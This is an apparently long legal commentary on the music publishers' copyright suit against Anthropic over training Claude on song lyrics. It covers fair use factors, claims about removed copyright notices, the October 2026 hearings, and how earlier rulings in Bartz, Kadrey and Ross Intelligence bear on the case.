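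Judge Chhabria took the opposing view in his 2025 fair use ruling for the Northern District of California. He wrote that copyright law is concerned "above all else" with the incentive for human beings to create. He and Anthropic both want the public to have more good work, and they disagree mainly about how to achieve that.

### Copying whole songs

Anthropic copied complete lyrics, which normally counts against a copier under the third fair use factor. It argues that training requires complete texts, because a model trained on texts with pieces missing learns less about how writing holds together over a verse or a page. The company also could not easily have taken only the unprotected part of a song, because the patterns it wanted exist only in the words.

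In the decision on Google's book search, the court was less concerned with how much Google copied than with how much it made available to the public as a possible substitute. By that test, full copies on a private server are acceptable if users see little of them. Anthropic says it has long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them, according to PayAuthors. Its third-factor argument therefore depends partly on how well those guardrails worked. When a filter fails, the public often gets the whole song, which Google's extracts never did for a book.

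Even if training on a song requires using all of it, the developer may not have needed to train on that song. The publishers cite Kaplan's declaration on this point.

### Harm that the publishers have not proved

Anthropic makes a legal and a factual argument about market harm. It argues that fair use is concerned with "substitution, not competition", so a copy that people use in place of a particular song counts against fair use, but a new lyric that competes with songs in general does not. It also denies that the publishers have any right to a market in training licences. On the facts, Anthropic argues that the publishers "have not met their burden to show undisputed market harm", and cites Universal's statement to investors that AI was not materially diluting its royalties.

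The publishers carry that burden only on their own motion, because fair use is a defence that Anthropic must prove. In *Campbell*, 2 Live Crew had offered no evidence about the market for a non-parody rap version of "Oh, Pretty Woman", so the Supreme Court would not give the group a final victory. If the record contains little evidence about harm, the publishers could therefore lose their motion without Anthropic winning its own.

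The industry groups make an argument against market dilution that does not depend on the evidence. They imagine the author of a children's book about a trip to the zoo, which no AI company has copied. If people use AI to write other popular zoo books, this author loses as much as one whose book was in the training text. They argue that a harm that falls equally on people whose work nobody copied cannot be the harm that the fourth factor measures. The example shows that it is hard to connect the injury to the copying. The publishers can answer that the model competes so well only because it was trained on books or songs, and that the law should not ignore a harm just because it also affects people whose work was not copied.

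The groups also raise the First Amendment. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court said that copyright's existing safeguards for speech are generally adequate, but that courts must look more closely if the law alters copyright's "traditional contours". The groups argue that treating new, non-infringing songs as a harm would be such a change. They want Judge Lee to avoid the theory because of this concern, but they do not ask her to decide the constitutional question.

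### Who could afford to license

The publishers say that Anthropic could buy licences. The Electronic Frontier Foundation replies that requiring licences for training text would leave AI development to the few companies rich enough to pay for them. It cites a study that found at least 64 per cent of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used data from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The archive holds more than 9.5 petabytes, some of it collected over a decade ago, and nobody could trace and pay the owners of all those pages.

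This argument applies more to Anthropic's smaller rivals than to Anthropic, which could afford to license songs from three publishing groups. It also depends on a ruling about lyrics extending to the whole web. A start-up that could not pay for lyrics might filter them out and use the rest of the archive, although other owners could still bring the same claim. The foundation also differs from Anthropic on guardrails, suggesting that filters companies adopt to avoid lawsuits may block lawful uses of copyrighted text.

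The other two briefs for Anthropic come from copyright law professors and from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, with Engine Advocacy, which represents start-ups. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* lists the coalition's brief as both supporting Anthropic's motion and opposing the publishers'. *Tech Groups Urge Court To Find AI Training Is Fair Use* (Weld, 2026) reports that five industry groups in all asked the judge to hold that training AI on copyrighted music is fair use. Like the publishers' supporters, these groups have an interest in the result. CCIA's members include Google and Amazon, which develop AI models and have invested in Anthropic.

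### The claim about removed copyright notices

One claim in the case falls under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 rather than copyright infringement. The Act forbids anyone to intentionally remove copyright management information, or to distribute copies knowing that someone has removed it. Either way, the defendant must also know, or have reason to know, that this will help or hide an infringement. Lawyers call these two requirements "double scienter", from the Latin for "knowingly".

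Judge Lee dismissed the claim in March 2025 because the publishers had not specifically alleged that Anthropic intentionally removed anything, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025). The publishers' new complaint alleged that Anthropic chose Newspaper after trying another text-cleaning tool, jusText, on a page with footnotes, an owner's name and a "© 2019" notice, and that jusText left all of these in place. Newspaper removed them, which Anthropic considered "a significant improvement".

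While that allegation concerned removal, the publishers based the second mental state on what Anthropic's founders knew about language models. By 2020, some of them had recognised that such models memorise a great deal of their training text and can repeat it. The publishers reasoned that a founder who knew this would also know that Claude might repeat lyrics, and that the notices would appear with them unless the training text was cleaned.

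Judge Lee of the Northern District of California found the inference plausible in her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025). Anthropic had objected that the allegations showed at most that it wanted the notices gone, not why. It cited an earlier ruling for OpenAI, but Lee distinguished that case because the plaintiffs there had made only conclusory allegations and had accused OpenAI of helping its users infringe, whereas the publishers accused Anthropic of hiding its own infringement.

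Anthropic's objection has more force now that the judge no longer has to take the allegations as true. Developers have an ordinary reason to strip notices and footnotes, since a model trained on this clutter will reproduce it. The company now also argues, more basically, that after almost two years of exchanging evidence the publishers "have not identified a single work in suit from which Anthropic removed CMI" (copyright management information). MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use* (2026) quotes this passage, in which the company also denies that the publishers have shown double scienter.

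To meet the first objection, the publishers would need evidence that at least one of the 499 lyrics had a title, credit or notice when Anthropic collected it and no longer had it after cleaning. A general preference for Newspaper is not evidence of that. The task may be harder because the publishers say the web collections contained unauthorised copies of lyrics, and a site that posts songs without permission may not display the publisher's notice. Such a site would probably still give the title, which the law also protects.

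In the Meta case, Judge Chhabria of the Northern District of California held that a defendant whose copying was fair use could not be liable for removing copyright notices, because there was no infringement to conceal. If Judge Lee agrees with him and finds that the training was fair use, most of the publishers' claim over removed notices will fail along with their infringement claim. The publishers might still argue that the removal concealed infringement in Claude's output.

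The Ninth Circuit has since made the claim harder to win when it is based on a model's output. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over AI tools that they said reproduced their code without credit. On 16 September 2026, a three-judge panel ruled against them in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026). It held that the tools created new works that had never contained the credit information, rather than removing it from copies of existing works. The panel declined to consider whether removing notices from training text breaks the law, because the programmers had forfeited that argument. The publishers' complaint about Newspaper concerns this kind of removal. The two sides have given Judge Lee conflicting readings of the decision, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic*. The ruling weakens any claim that Claude breaks the law just by giving lyrics without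 credits, but it leaves her free to decide what Anthropic did to the text before training.

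## What Judge Lee asked at the October 2026 hearings

The two sides finished their main written arguments on 8 September, when Anthropic filed its reply. Judge Lee then questioned their lawyers on 21 and 30 October. News reports quote a few of her words directly but mostly paraphrase her, and one reporter gives an impression of which way she was leaning.

### A day on the cross-motions

Law360 reported that Judge Lee "appeared open" to Anthropic's defence of its training at the "daylong" hearing on 21 October, though this was the reporter's impression and not something she said. According to Law360, she did say that mash-up lyrics might be fair use, and she asked how to "slice and dice" the scope of the case.

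Neither remark is about training. Claude writes mash-ups for users after it has been trained, so a judge could accept some mash-ups and still find the training unlawful, or the reverse. The reporter may have had other grounds for thinking Judge Lee was open to the defence, but the mash-up remark is weak evidence that she was.

Judge Lee also wanted the publishers to explain how Claude's skill at writing lyrics supports their claim of a threat to demand for their works, according to EconoTimes, which relied partly on Reuters. For that skill to reduce demand, people must use Claude to write lyrics, and they or their listeners must then want fewer songs by human writers, including the songs these publishers control. The publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, had evidence that people use Claude this way, a count of nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months. The count does not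 show what those people would have done without Claude. Sonal Mehta, for Anthropic, argued that the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other large language model.

The publishers had tried to ease this requirement in a brief of 17 August. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), they argue that they need only show that harm would be likely if the use became widespread. They would then not have to prove losses to date, but they would still have to explain how widespread use would reduce demand for their songs, as the judge had asked.

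Her question is also relevant to how to divide the case. Synthetic lyrics copy no particular song, so competition from them helps the publishers only if the judge counts it as an effect of the earlier copying for training.

### The second hearing

The court had scheduled the second hearing for different motions. PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), written between the two hearings, reported that the lawyers had argued the cross-motions on 21 October and that "remaining expert motions" were set for 30 October. In an expert motion, one side typically asks the judge to exclude or limit the opinion of the other side's expert witness. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering the opinion must show that the opinion probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods.

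Such motions can affect summary judgment, because a judge may rely only on evidence that a party could present at trial. If she excludes the only expert evidence on one side of a factual dispute, there may be no dispute left for a jury to decide.

The discussion on 30 October nevertheless returned to fair use. Law360 reported that Judge Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and voiced an "overarching concern" that she could not get clear answers about the categories of AI output in the case. Law360 used the word "frustration" to describe her mood. It did not say in its summary which side had failed to give her clear answers, and the categories are somewhat unclear in both sides' positions.

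Expert evidence could easily have led her back to the categories. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic cites expert analysis that its current guardrails are "extremely effective" and that Claude has not reduced interest in online lyrics. An expert who measures how often guardrails fail must first decide what counts as a failure. If Claude writes six lines of an existing chorus followed by four new ones, one expert could count that as a reproduced lyric and another as a new song with a borrowed passage. Their failure rates would then differ even if they had read the same answers.

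### Which acts belong together

Well before the hearings, the parties disagreed about how to group the acts. In their August brief, the publishers say Anthropic copied whole lyrics so that Claude could produce verbatim copies, derivatives and machine-made substitutes. Williams, in McKool Smith's *AI Litigation Tracker*, reports the publishers' argument that lyrics are useful as training data only for generating lyrics. If that is right, the training copies have no purpose apart from the output.

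Anthropic replied in September that the publishers were wrongly treating training and output as a single use. It said this was contrary to *Warhol*, in which the Supreme Court judged only the magazine licence. Anthropic also says it gathered lyrics "only as a byproduct" of assembling a large and varied collection, according to MLex's *Anthropic files reply for judgment against music publishers' US copyright claims* (2026).

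| Act | How the publishers want it judged | How Anthropic wants it judged |
|---|---|---|
| Copying for training | Together with the output, as one use meant to supply lyrics | Separately from infringing output, as a step in building a general-purpose model |
| Reproduced lyrics | Together with training, as evidence of its purpose, and as infringement by Anthropic | Apart from training, as copies made by the person who typed the request |
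| Mash-up lyrics | Together with training, as unlicensed derivative works | Apart from training, with the same argument about who makes the copy |
| Synthetic lyrics | Together with training, as substitutes that harm the market | As new content that supports the case for training, but not as market harm |

The publishers treat training and output as one use and also ask the judge to find that each infringes. These positions are compatible, since a company can commit two infringing acts for one purpose. But they leave open what happens to the training claim if she finds some of the output lawful.

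Anthropic's grouping is harder to defend. It wants training judged apart from the output, yet Mehta told the judge that the training was transformative and led to new content, which is output. The company in effect counts the outputs it likes towards the purpose of training and leaves out the reproduced lyrics. It can reply that purpose depends on what a company was trying to build, and that it built guardrails to prevent reproduced lyrics. That explains why it treats a reproduced chorus differently from a new poem, but it helps less with a mash-up, which is partly both. This may be the sort of argument the judge had in mind when she said "slippery".

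### Why the output is hard to sort

The publishers' descriptions of the output vary. MLex's *Music publishers move for judgment in US infringement case against Anthropic* (2026) describes two kinds of harm in their March motion. Existing lyrics supplied by Claude compete with licensed sources, and machine-generated lyrics displace human-written ones. PayAuthors' summary of the same motion adds a third kind of output between the copies and the substitutes, "distorted versions" of existing lyrics. A distorted version might be a failed attempt to recall a song or a deliberate rewrite, and it is not obvious which of the two markets it harms.

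Whether an output is a reproduced lyric or a mash-up depends on how much Claude changed. If a user asks for a song and Claude gets two lines wrong, the user has still received most of the song, and few people would call the result a remix. A mash-up becomes more like a synthetic lyric as the borrowed part shrinks. Copyright does not protect stock phrases such as "baby, come back to me", which thousands of songs share.

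Courts handle this second border by asking whether two works are substantially similar in their protected expression. Under the Ninth Circuit's two-part test, a judge can compare specific elements of the works, with help from experts, but a jury normally decides whether an ordinary audience would find them similar. Mash-ups are therefore the category least suited to a decision without trial, unless the parties agree on which passages Claude borrowed and how much they matter.

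Judge Lee remarked that mash-ups might be fair use, but that applies to only some of them. If Claude borrowed nothing that copyright protects, there is no infringement to defend. If it did borrow protected lines, the reason for borrowing matters. A user who asks Claude to turn a famous love song into a complaint about its own sentimentality has a parody argument like 2 Live Crew's in *Campbell*. That argument isn't available to a user who asks for a new country song and receives another writer's chorus, and who may not realise the chorus is borrowed.

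In the parody example, it also matters whose purpose the judge considers. The user wants to mock a song, while Anthropic wants to provide a paid service. In the Kinko's case, the court judged the copy shop by its own commercial purpose, not its customers' educational one. If Judge Lee takes the same approach and finds that Anthropic made the copy, the user's parodic purpose may not help the company much. If she finds that the user made it, the parody argument applies directly. She therefore cannot fully answer the fair use question about mash-ups until she decides who is responsible for them.

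The sides also distinguish outputs by who requested them. The publishers say their investigators obtained lyrics from all 499 songs. Anthropic said in its September reply, as summarised by MLex, that the complaint lacks any example of an infringing output. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic is excluding answers requested by the publishers' agents, as its earlier argument about those agents suggests. If a judge asks how many infringing outputs there are, the lawyers could give very different numbers, depending on whether they count those answers.

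### What a split ruling would do

Rule 56 lets a judge "slice and dice" in the way Judge Lee described. If she does not grant everything a party asked for, she can declare particular facts settled and send the rest to trial. For example, she might rule on training now, treat it as established that certain answers repeat certain lyrics, and leave a jury to decide who made those copies.

If Judge Lee found the training fair but some reproduced lyrics infringing, Anthropic could defend how it built Claude but would still owe money for those lyrics. It would also have a strong reason to improve its guardrails. She could instead find the training unlawful and hold that users, not Anthropic, make the copies in Claude's answers. Anthropic would then be liable for the copies on its servers even if no member of the public ever received a lyric.

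A split ruling would probably affect damages less than it would affect Anthropic's future conduct. A copyright owner who registered a work in time can choose statutory damages instead of proving its losses. Congress set these at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A court makes one award per work, however many times the defendant copied it. For all 499 songs, the total would be between about $374,000 and about $75 million. If the publishers lost on training but proved that Claude's answers infringed every song, the range would be the same, although a judge or jury might choose a lower figure within it.

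Unclear categories of output are a risk for whichever side has the burden of proof. The publishers must identify the answers they say infringe, and Anthropic must show which uses are fair. Judge Lee has already refused the publishers an injunction against training when they could not define what they wanted. If neither side can tell her what belongs in each category, she has good reason to deny both motions on the output and decide only the training claim.

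### How much the questions predict

In May 2025, before Judge Alsup ruled in the authors' case against Anthropic, a law professor warned in *Judge Alsup says he's leaning to accept fair use by Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) that it is "risky, if not foolish" to predict a ruling from oral argument. Judges often press the side they favour to test an argument they expect to adopt. They also ask about points that never appear in the decision.

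The two earlier AI cases in the same court do not fully support the warning. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Hints Anthropic's AI Training on Books Is Fair Use* (2025) reported that Alsup was inclined to find the first copies of pirated books unlawful and the later uses fair, but added, "Sometimes I say that and change my mind." A month later he ruled much as he had indicated. Judge Chhabria said at a hearing in the Meta case that he had twisted himself "into a pretzel". Bloomberg Law's *Meta's AI Model Leaves Judge Twisting Over Market 'Obliteration'* (2025) reported him saying that AI might in theory obliterate the market for copyrighted works, but that evidence of harm to these authors' books was thin. He then ruled for Meta but warned that training would not be fair use in many circumstances.

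Alsup had announced a provisional conclusion and Chhabria had given his view of the evidence, but Judge Lee's reported remarks contain neither. She said that mash-ups might be fair use, which leaves her free to decide that they are not. She also called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", but she could still accept the defence. The first remark may have given Anthropic some encouragement, but the second, nine days later, would have removed much of it.

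Her earlier hearing in this case is another reason for caution. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Music Publishers Spar Over AI's Lyrical Intentions* (2024) reported that she questioned both sides for four hours on 25 November 2024 about fair use and the proposed injunction. When she ruled, she did not decide whether training on copyrighted material is lawful, calling it "an open question", according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Prohibit Anthropic From Using Lyrics To Train AI*.

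That decision took exactly four months. Four months from 21 October would be late February 2027. Alsup and Chhabria each ruled within two months of their hearings. The court has since dismissed the claims in the publishers' second suit, with permission to amend them, but no ruling on the cross-motions had been reported by early December 2026.

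## How earlier courts ruled on AI training, and how each side uses them

Judge Lee can draw on three earlier US cases about fair use in AI training. In her own court, Judge Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June 2025, and Judge Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. Both cases concerned language models trained on books, and the AI company won on training in each. In the third case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a Delaware judge ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in September 2026.

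### *Bartz v. Anthropic*: one company, three kinds of copying

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. According to Alsup's *Order on Fair Use*, an Anthropic co-founder had begun collecting books in early 2021 by downloading Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated copies. The company then downloaded at least seven million more from two other pirate libraries. In 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and started buying print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut out the pages, scanned them and discarded the paper.

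Anthropic argued that it had put all these copies to a single use, training. Alsup disagreed and ruled separately on the training copies, the scanned books and the pirated library.

Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use. The models learned statistical relationships between fragments of text so that they could write something new, and he compared them to a reader who hopes to become a writer. Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, so he had to assume the authors' version of the facts. He took it as given that the models had memorised the books almost word for word, that AI would produce an explosion of competing works, and that a market in training licences could develop. Anthropic won on training despite these assumptions, which makes the ruling more useful to the company as a statement of law, but the publishers cannot cite them as findings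 of fact.

Alsup accepted the scanning on narrower grounds, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed. The number of copies therefore did not rise, and nothing suggested that any scan had left the company.

Alsup viewed the pirated library differently because Anthropic kept the books even after deciding not to train on them. He treated building a permanent, general-purpose library as a separate use, in which pirated copies replaced copies Anthropic could have bought. He quoted the company's own lawyer against it: "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose." He also doubted that any company could justify taking a book from a pirate site when it was for sale, but he did not base his decision on that.

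Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library. According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, Anthropic settled in August 2025 for around $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. The settlement covers only past liability for pirated works, so it was not a payment for training. Because the case settled, the Ninth Circuit never reviewed Alsup's ruling that the training was fair use.

The ruling on piracy helps the music publishers less than the size of the settlement suggests. Alsup contrasted Anthropic's library with a search engine that had copied pirated photographs incidentally while indexing the whole web. The lyrics in this case came mainly from the web, so Anthropic's copying of them is closer to what the search engine did. The publishers can answer that Anthropic could have left out lyric sites, whereas a search engine has to copy a page to index it.

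### *Kadrey v. Meta*: a win on thin evidence

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta over its Llama models. According to Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, but found that individual authors, not publishers, usually held the rights it needed. After the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, Meta trained on books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, including at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

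Both sides asked for summary judgment, as they have in the lyrics case. Chhabria found the first factor easy to decide. He called Meta's use highly transformative because people use Llama to edit emails, translate passages or write skits, whereas they read the authors' books for entertainment or education.

Chhabria called two of the authors' arguments about market harm "clear losers". The first was that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books. But even with prompts designed to extract memorised text, Meta's expert could not get more than 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks) from any of the books, and the authors' own expert said that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of them. The second was that the authors had lost fees for training licences, a loss that Chhabria, like Alsup, did not count as a harm.

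He thought the authors might have won with a third argument, that Llama would flood the market with similar books. But they hardly raised it and offered no evidence for it. According to Publishers Weekly, he wrote that they "never so much as mentioned it in their complaint". He therefore ruled for Meta, saying the authors had "made the wrong arguments", but warned that unlicensed training would be illegal in many circumstances. Because the case was not a class action, the ruling affects only the thirteen authors who sued.

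Sookman (2025) quotes a passage from the opinion that is less favorable to copyright owners. Because Meta's use was highly transformative, Chhabria said, the authors "needed to win decisively on the fourth factor". This is hard to reconcile with the rule, which he also stated, that the company claiming fair use bears the burden of proof. If Judge Lee follows him and finds Claude's training highly transformative, the publishers will need strong evidence of market harm, and pointing to gaps in Anthropic's evidence will not be enough.

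### Where the two judges disagree

Alsup and Chhabria reached the same result on each of the four factors for training, but they gave different reasons and treated the pirated copies differently.

| Question | Alsup in *Bartz* (training copies, except in the last row) | Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Favours Anthropic: exceedingly transformative | Favours Meta: highly transformative |
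| Commercial gain | Not discussed for the training copies | Relevant, but not enough to change the first factor |
| Nature of the work | Against Anthropic: the books are expressive | Against Meta: the books are expressive |
| Amount copied | Favours Anthropic: training needs vast amounts of text, and users received none of the books | Favours Meta: a model learns more from a whole book than from part of one |
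| Market harm | Favours Anthropic: competition from new works is not a harm that copyright law recognises | Favours Meta, but only because the authors had no evidence of such competition |
| Pirated sources | A separate, unfair use when Anthropic kept the books as a library | A relevant consideration, but not an automatic win for the authors |

Alsup and Chhabria disagree most about market harm. Chhabria considers it more important than the purpose of the copying, and he accused Alsup of "blowing off the most important factor in the fair use analysis". In *Bartz*, Alsup assumed that AI-written books would displace the plaintiffs' books and still ruled against them on training, so even excellent evidence of displacement would not have changed the result. With that evidence, they might well have won before Chhabria. The publishers' evidence about synthetic lyrics could therefore decide the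 training claim if Judge Lee follows Chhabria, but it would hardly matter if she follows Alsup.

The judges also disagree about how far to separate a company's acts when assessing fair use. Alsup considered what Anthropic did with each set of copies, and rejected the idea that an exciting product excuses every step that led to it. Chhabria thought that calling Meta's downloads piracy assumed the answer, since the fair use analysis is meant to decide whether the copying was unlawful.

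Their opinions also complicate Anthropic's comparison between training and human learning. Alsup accepted the comparison, but the plaintiffs in *Bartz* had raised it. They argued that if training a model is like teaching a person to read and write, it is an ordinary use of a book, and they should be able to forbid it. A group of law professors made a similar argument against Meta. Chhabria answered that a model does not read as people do, and that training it produces a tool anyone can use to create new work. He thought these differences made training more transformative under the first factor and more dangerous to authors under the fourth.

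On the second factor, Meta argued that it wanted only the functional side of the books, such as statistics about word order and grammar. Chhabria replied that word order, word choice and syntax are how writers express themselves. Anthropic says it used lyrics to learn patterns of language, so it faces the same objection. The point did little to hurt Meta's case, but it supports the music bodies' attempt to distinguish *Sega v. Accolade*.

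### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*: a search tool that competed with its source

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each decision. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a rival search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions.

To train its program, Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's staff used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. The program learned from the memos which passages answer which questions, but it didn't show headnotes to its users.

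In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the Delaware trial court, refused to decide fair use without a jury. On 11 February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* (Englund and Marino, 2025) describes this as the first time a US court had reached a conclusion on fair use in AI training. Bibas counted the second and third factors in Ross's favour, because headnotes involve little creativity and Ross did not show them to the public. But he found that Ross had the same broad purpose as Westlaw. He also found that Ross had set out to build a market substitute for Westlaw (Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). Those two findings were enough for Thomson Reuters to win.

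Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) described the argument on 11 June 2026 as the first in a federal appeals court about fair use in AI training. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Ross's lawyer conceded there that "at some level" its product and Westlaw are the same to a user. Ross relied heavily on the court's April ruling for UpCodes, a website that republishes building standards word for word. The court had found that use probably fair because the standards had become part of the law and their owner had not shown that the site was taking its market. Thomson Reuters had better evidence of harm, since some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross.

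On 29 September, the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. She also noted that Ross's program was not generative, since it returned existing passages and created no new expression.

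Lawyers disagree about how broadly the decision applies. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argued in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's analysis should worry companies that make generative AI. Authors Alliance called the ruling a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately in pending AI cases.

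### What binds Judge Lee

A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other trial judges, even in the same court, or the same judge in a later case. The Supreme Court restated this rule in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011). Chhabria, for example, rejected part of Alsup's reasoning two days after Alsup published it. Anthropic's win in *Bartz* also does not bind the music publishers, because they were not parties to that case.

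A federal appeals court's rulings bind only the trial courts in its own region. *Ross* is binding in Delaware but not in California, so Judge Lee must follow the Ninth Circuit and the Supreme Court instead. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled on fair use in AI training when she heard argument. According to The News International, Alsup and Chhabria were the only federal judges in California who had addressed the question.

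Judge Lee may still adopt reasoning that she finds persuasive. *Bartz* carries some weight because it concerns the same company and product. The *Ross* decision has the authority of an appeals court, but it came three weeks after the main written arguments ended. The publishers' March motion relies on Bibas's earlier ruling in that case, which the appeals decision has since strengthened.

### Anthropic's use of the rulings

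Anthropic relies on Alsup and Chhabria's shared holding that training a language model is a highly transformative use of the text. When *Bartz* came out, Law360 quoted the company as welcoming Alsup's description of training as "transformative — spectacularly so". The judges' agreement helps Anthropic a good deal because they disagreed openly about markets, and Chhabria was plainly worried about authors' incomes, yet both thought the first factor was clear. Both also cited *Warhol*, which makes it harder to argue that *Warhol* rules out their conclusion.

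Anthropic's position on separate uses has changed, however. In *Bartz* it wanted Alsup to treat everything from the first download to the finished model as one use. It now tells Judge Lee that training and output are different uses and that the publishers are wrong to merge them. Anthropic can hold both positions without contradiction because the first concerns the library, which came before training, and the second concerns output, which comes after. But Alsup rejected the first argument by analyzing each use separately, and Anthropic now depends on that method.

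### No infringing output

In their motion, Concord Music Group and the other publishers answer that neither book case involved infringing output. Alsup wrote that if users had seen infringing text, the authors "would have a different case", and he relied on the absence of infringing output in weighing the first, third and fourth factors. Chhabria said it would be easier to find market harm if a model could regurgitate the books it was trained on.

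The distinction is strong on the amount copied and on market harm. Alsup called the copying "especially reasonable" because the public received none of the books. Judge Lee could not say the same about lyrics if she accepts that Claude gave the publishers' investigators the words of all 499 songs. Alsup also wrote that Anthropic's filters kept infringing text from reaching users, but the authors in his case had not alleged otherwise, so his remark is not evidence that the filters worked for songs.

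The length of the works also matters, because fifty words and punctuation marks are a trivial part of a novel but can make up the whole chorus of a song. A model that reproduced no more text than Llama did could still output the best-known part of a lyric.

The distinction is weaker on the purpose of training. Alsup found the training transformative even assuming the models had memorised the books. His remark about a "different case" may mean only that authors could sue over the output, and he added that they "could bring such a case" if the output became infringing. On that reading, the training would still be fair use and Anthropic would face separate claims over what Claude wrote, which is roughly how Anthropic wants Judge Lee to divide the issues. Anthropic can also point out that Alsup was writing about text that reached users, not text that a plaintiff's investigators had asked for.

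### Text in general

The publishers also say that Alsup and Chhabria considered the use of text in general, without asking how the companies used the plaintiffs' own works or whether they needed them. This is a poor description of *Bartz*, in which Alsup accepted that Anthropic had chosen books like the authors' for their creative expression, because customers wanted Claude's writing to be as compelling, and that it could have used other books, or none. He still found the copying reasonably necessary, because a model needs so much text that using any one work was "about as reasonable as the next".

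That passage addresses the argument the publishers base on Jared Kaplan's declaration, in which he called works like theirs "fungible". The publishers say interchangeability proves that Anthropic did not need their works, but Alsup treated it as a reason to excuse the copying of each work. Judge Lee may prefer the publishers' view, but she would be disagreeing with Alsup on a point he addressed.

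The publishers have a stronger argument if they focus on lyrics as a category. In both book cases, the evidence showed why the companies wanted books in particular. Anthropic had concluded that books were the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate model, and an expert for Meta explained that books are "long but consistent", which helps a model handle long passages. Lyrics are short and repetitive, and Anthropic says it collected them only as a byproduct, so it has less evidence that it needed lyrics than it had for books.

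Chhabria found no indication that Meta had built Llama to write books that would compete with the authors'. In a footnote, he wrote that training a model designed to produce works that compete with those it was trained on "could be less transformative", though probably still transformative to some degree. The publishers say Anthropic's internal records show that it wanted Claude to supply lyrics, which is the kind of evidence Chhabria found missing. But the footnote contrasts a model designed to compete with a general-purpose one, and Claude is general-purpose, so the footnote helps the publishers only if Judge Lee considers the lyrics separately from the rest of Claude's training.

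### Too little weight on profit

Third, the publishers object that both judges gave too little weight to commercial use, which, under *Warhol*, courts must balance against any difference in purpose. They are right about *Bartz*, where Alsup discussed Anthropic's commercial motives when he considered the scanned books but not when he found the training copies transformative.

The publishers go too far in saying that Chhabria "failed to give any weight" to commerciality in *Kadrey*. He cited Meta's forecast that generative AI would bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, and he criticised the company for trying to dismiss such figures. He concluded that the money did not outweigh such a transformative purpose, but said that it could matter a great deal if the copying harmed the market.

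This objection is unlikely to change the result by itself, because under *Warhol* the weight of commercial use depends on the purpose of the copying. If Judge Lee finds that Anthropic copied lyrics to supply lyrics, its revenue will count strongly against it, and the publishers will probably have won the first factor already. If she finds that it copied them to build a general-purpose model, she will probably treat the revenue much as Chhabria did.

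### *Ross* as the publishers' alternative

The publishers call Bibas's opinion "more instructive" than the two book rulings. They argue that Anthropic took lyrics to make it easier to build a tool that supplies or replaces lyrics, just as Ross took headnotes to make it easier to build a competing research tool.

*Ross* helps the publishers most by showing that a company can infringe through copies its users never see, if it uses them to build a competitor. Ross's users never saw the headnotes, and Ross still lost. *Warhol* does not help the publishers on this point. The publishers also have a better second-factor argument than Thomson Reuters had, because lyrics are far more creative than summaries of court decisions.

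The comparison is less convincing for the products. Ross sold only the service that Westlaw sold, whereas Claude can supply lyrics but also does many things that no music publisher offers. Alsup had already distinguished Bibas's decision because Ross's program was not generative, and the Third Circuit later pointed out the same difference. This difference favours Anthropic on the purpose of the use but may not on market harm, because a program that can write new songs could compete with songwriters in a way that Ross's search engine never competed with headnote writers.

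## Whether the purpose to judge is training in general or the use of lyrics

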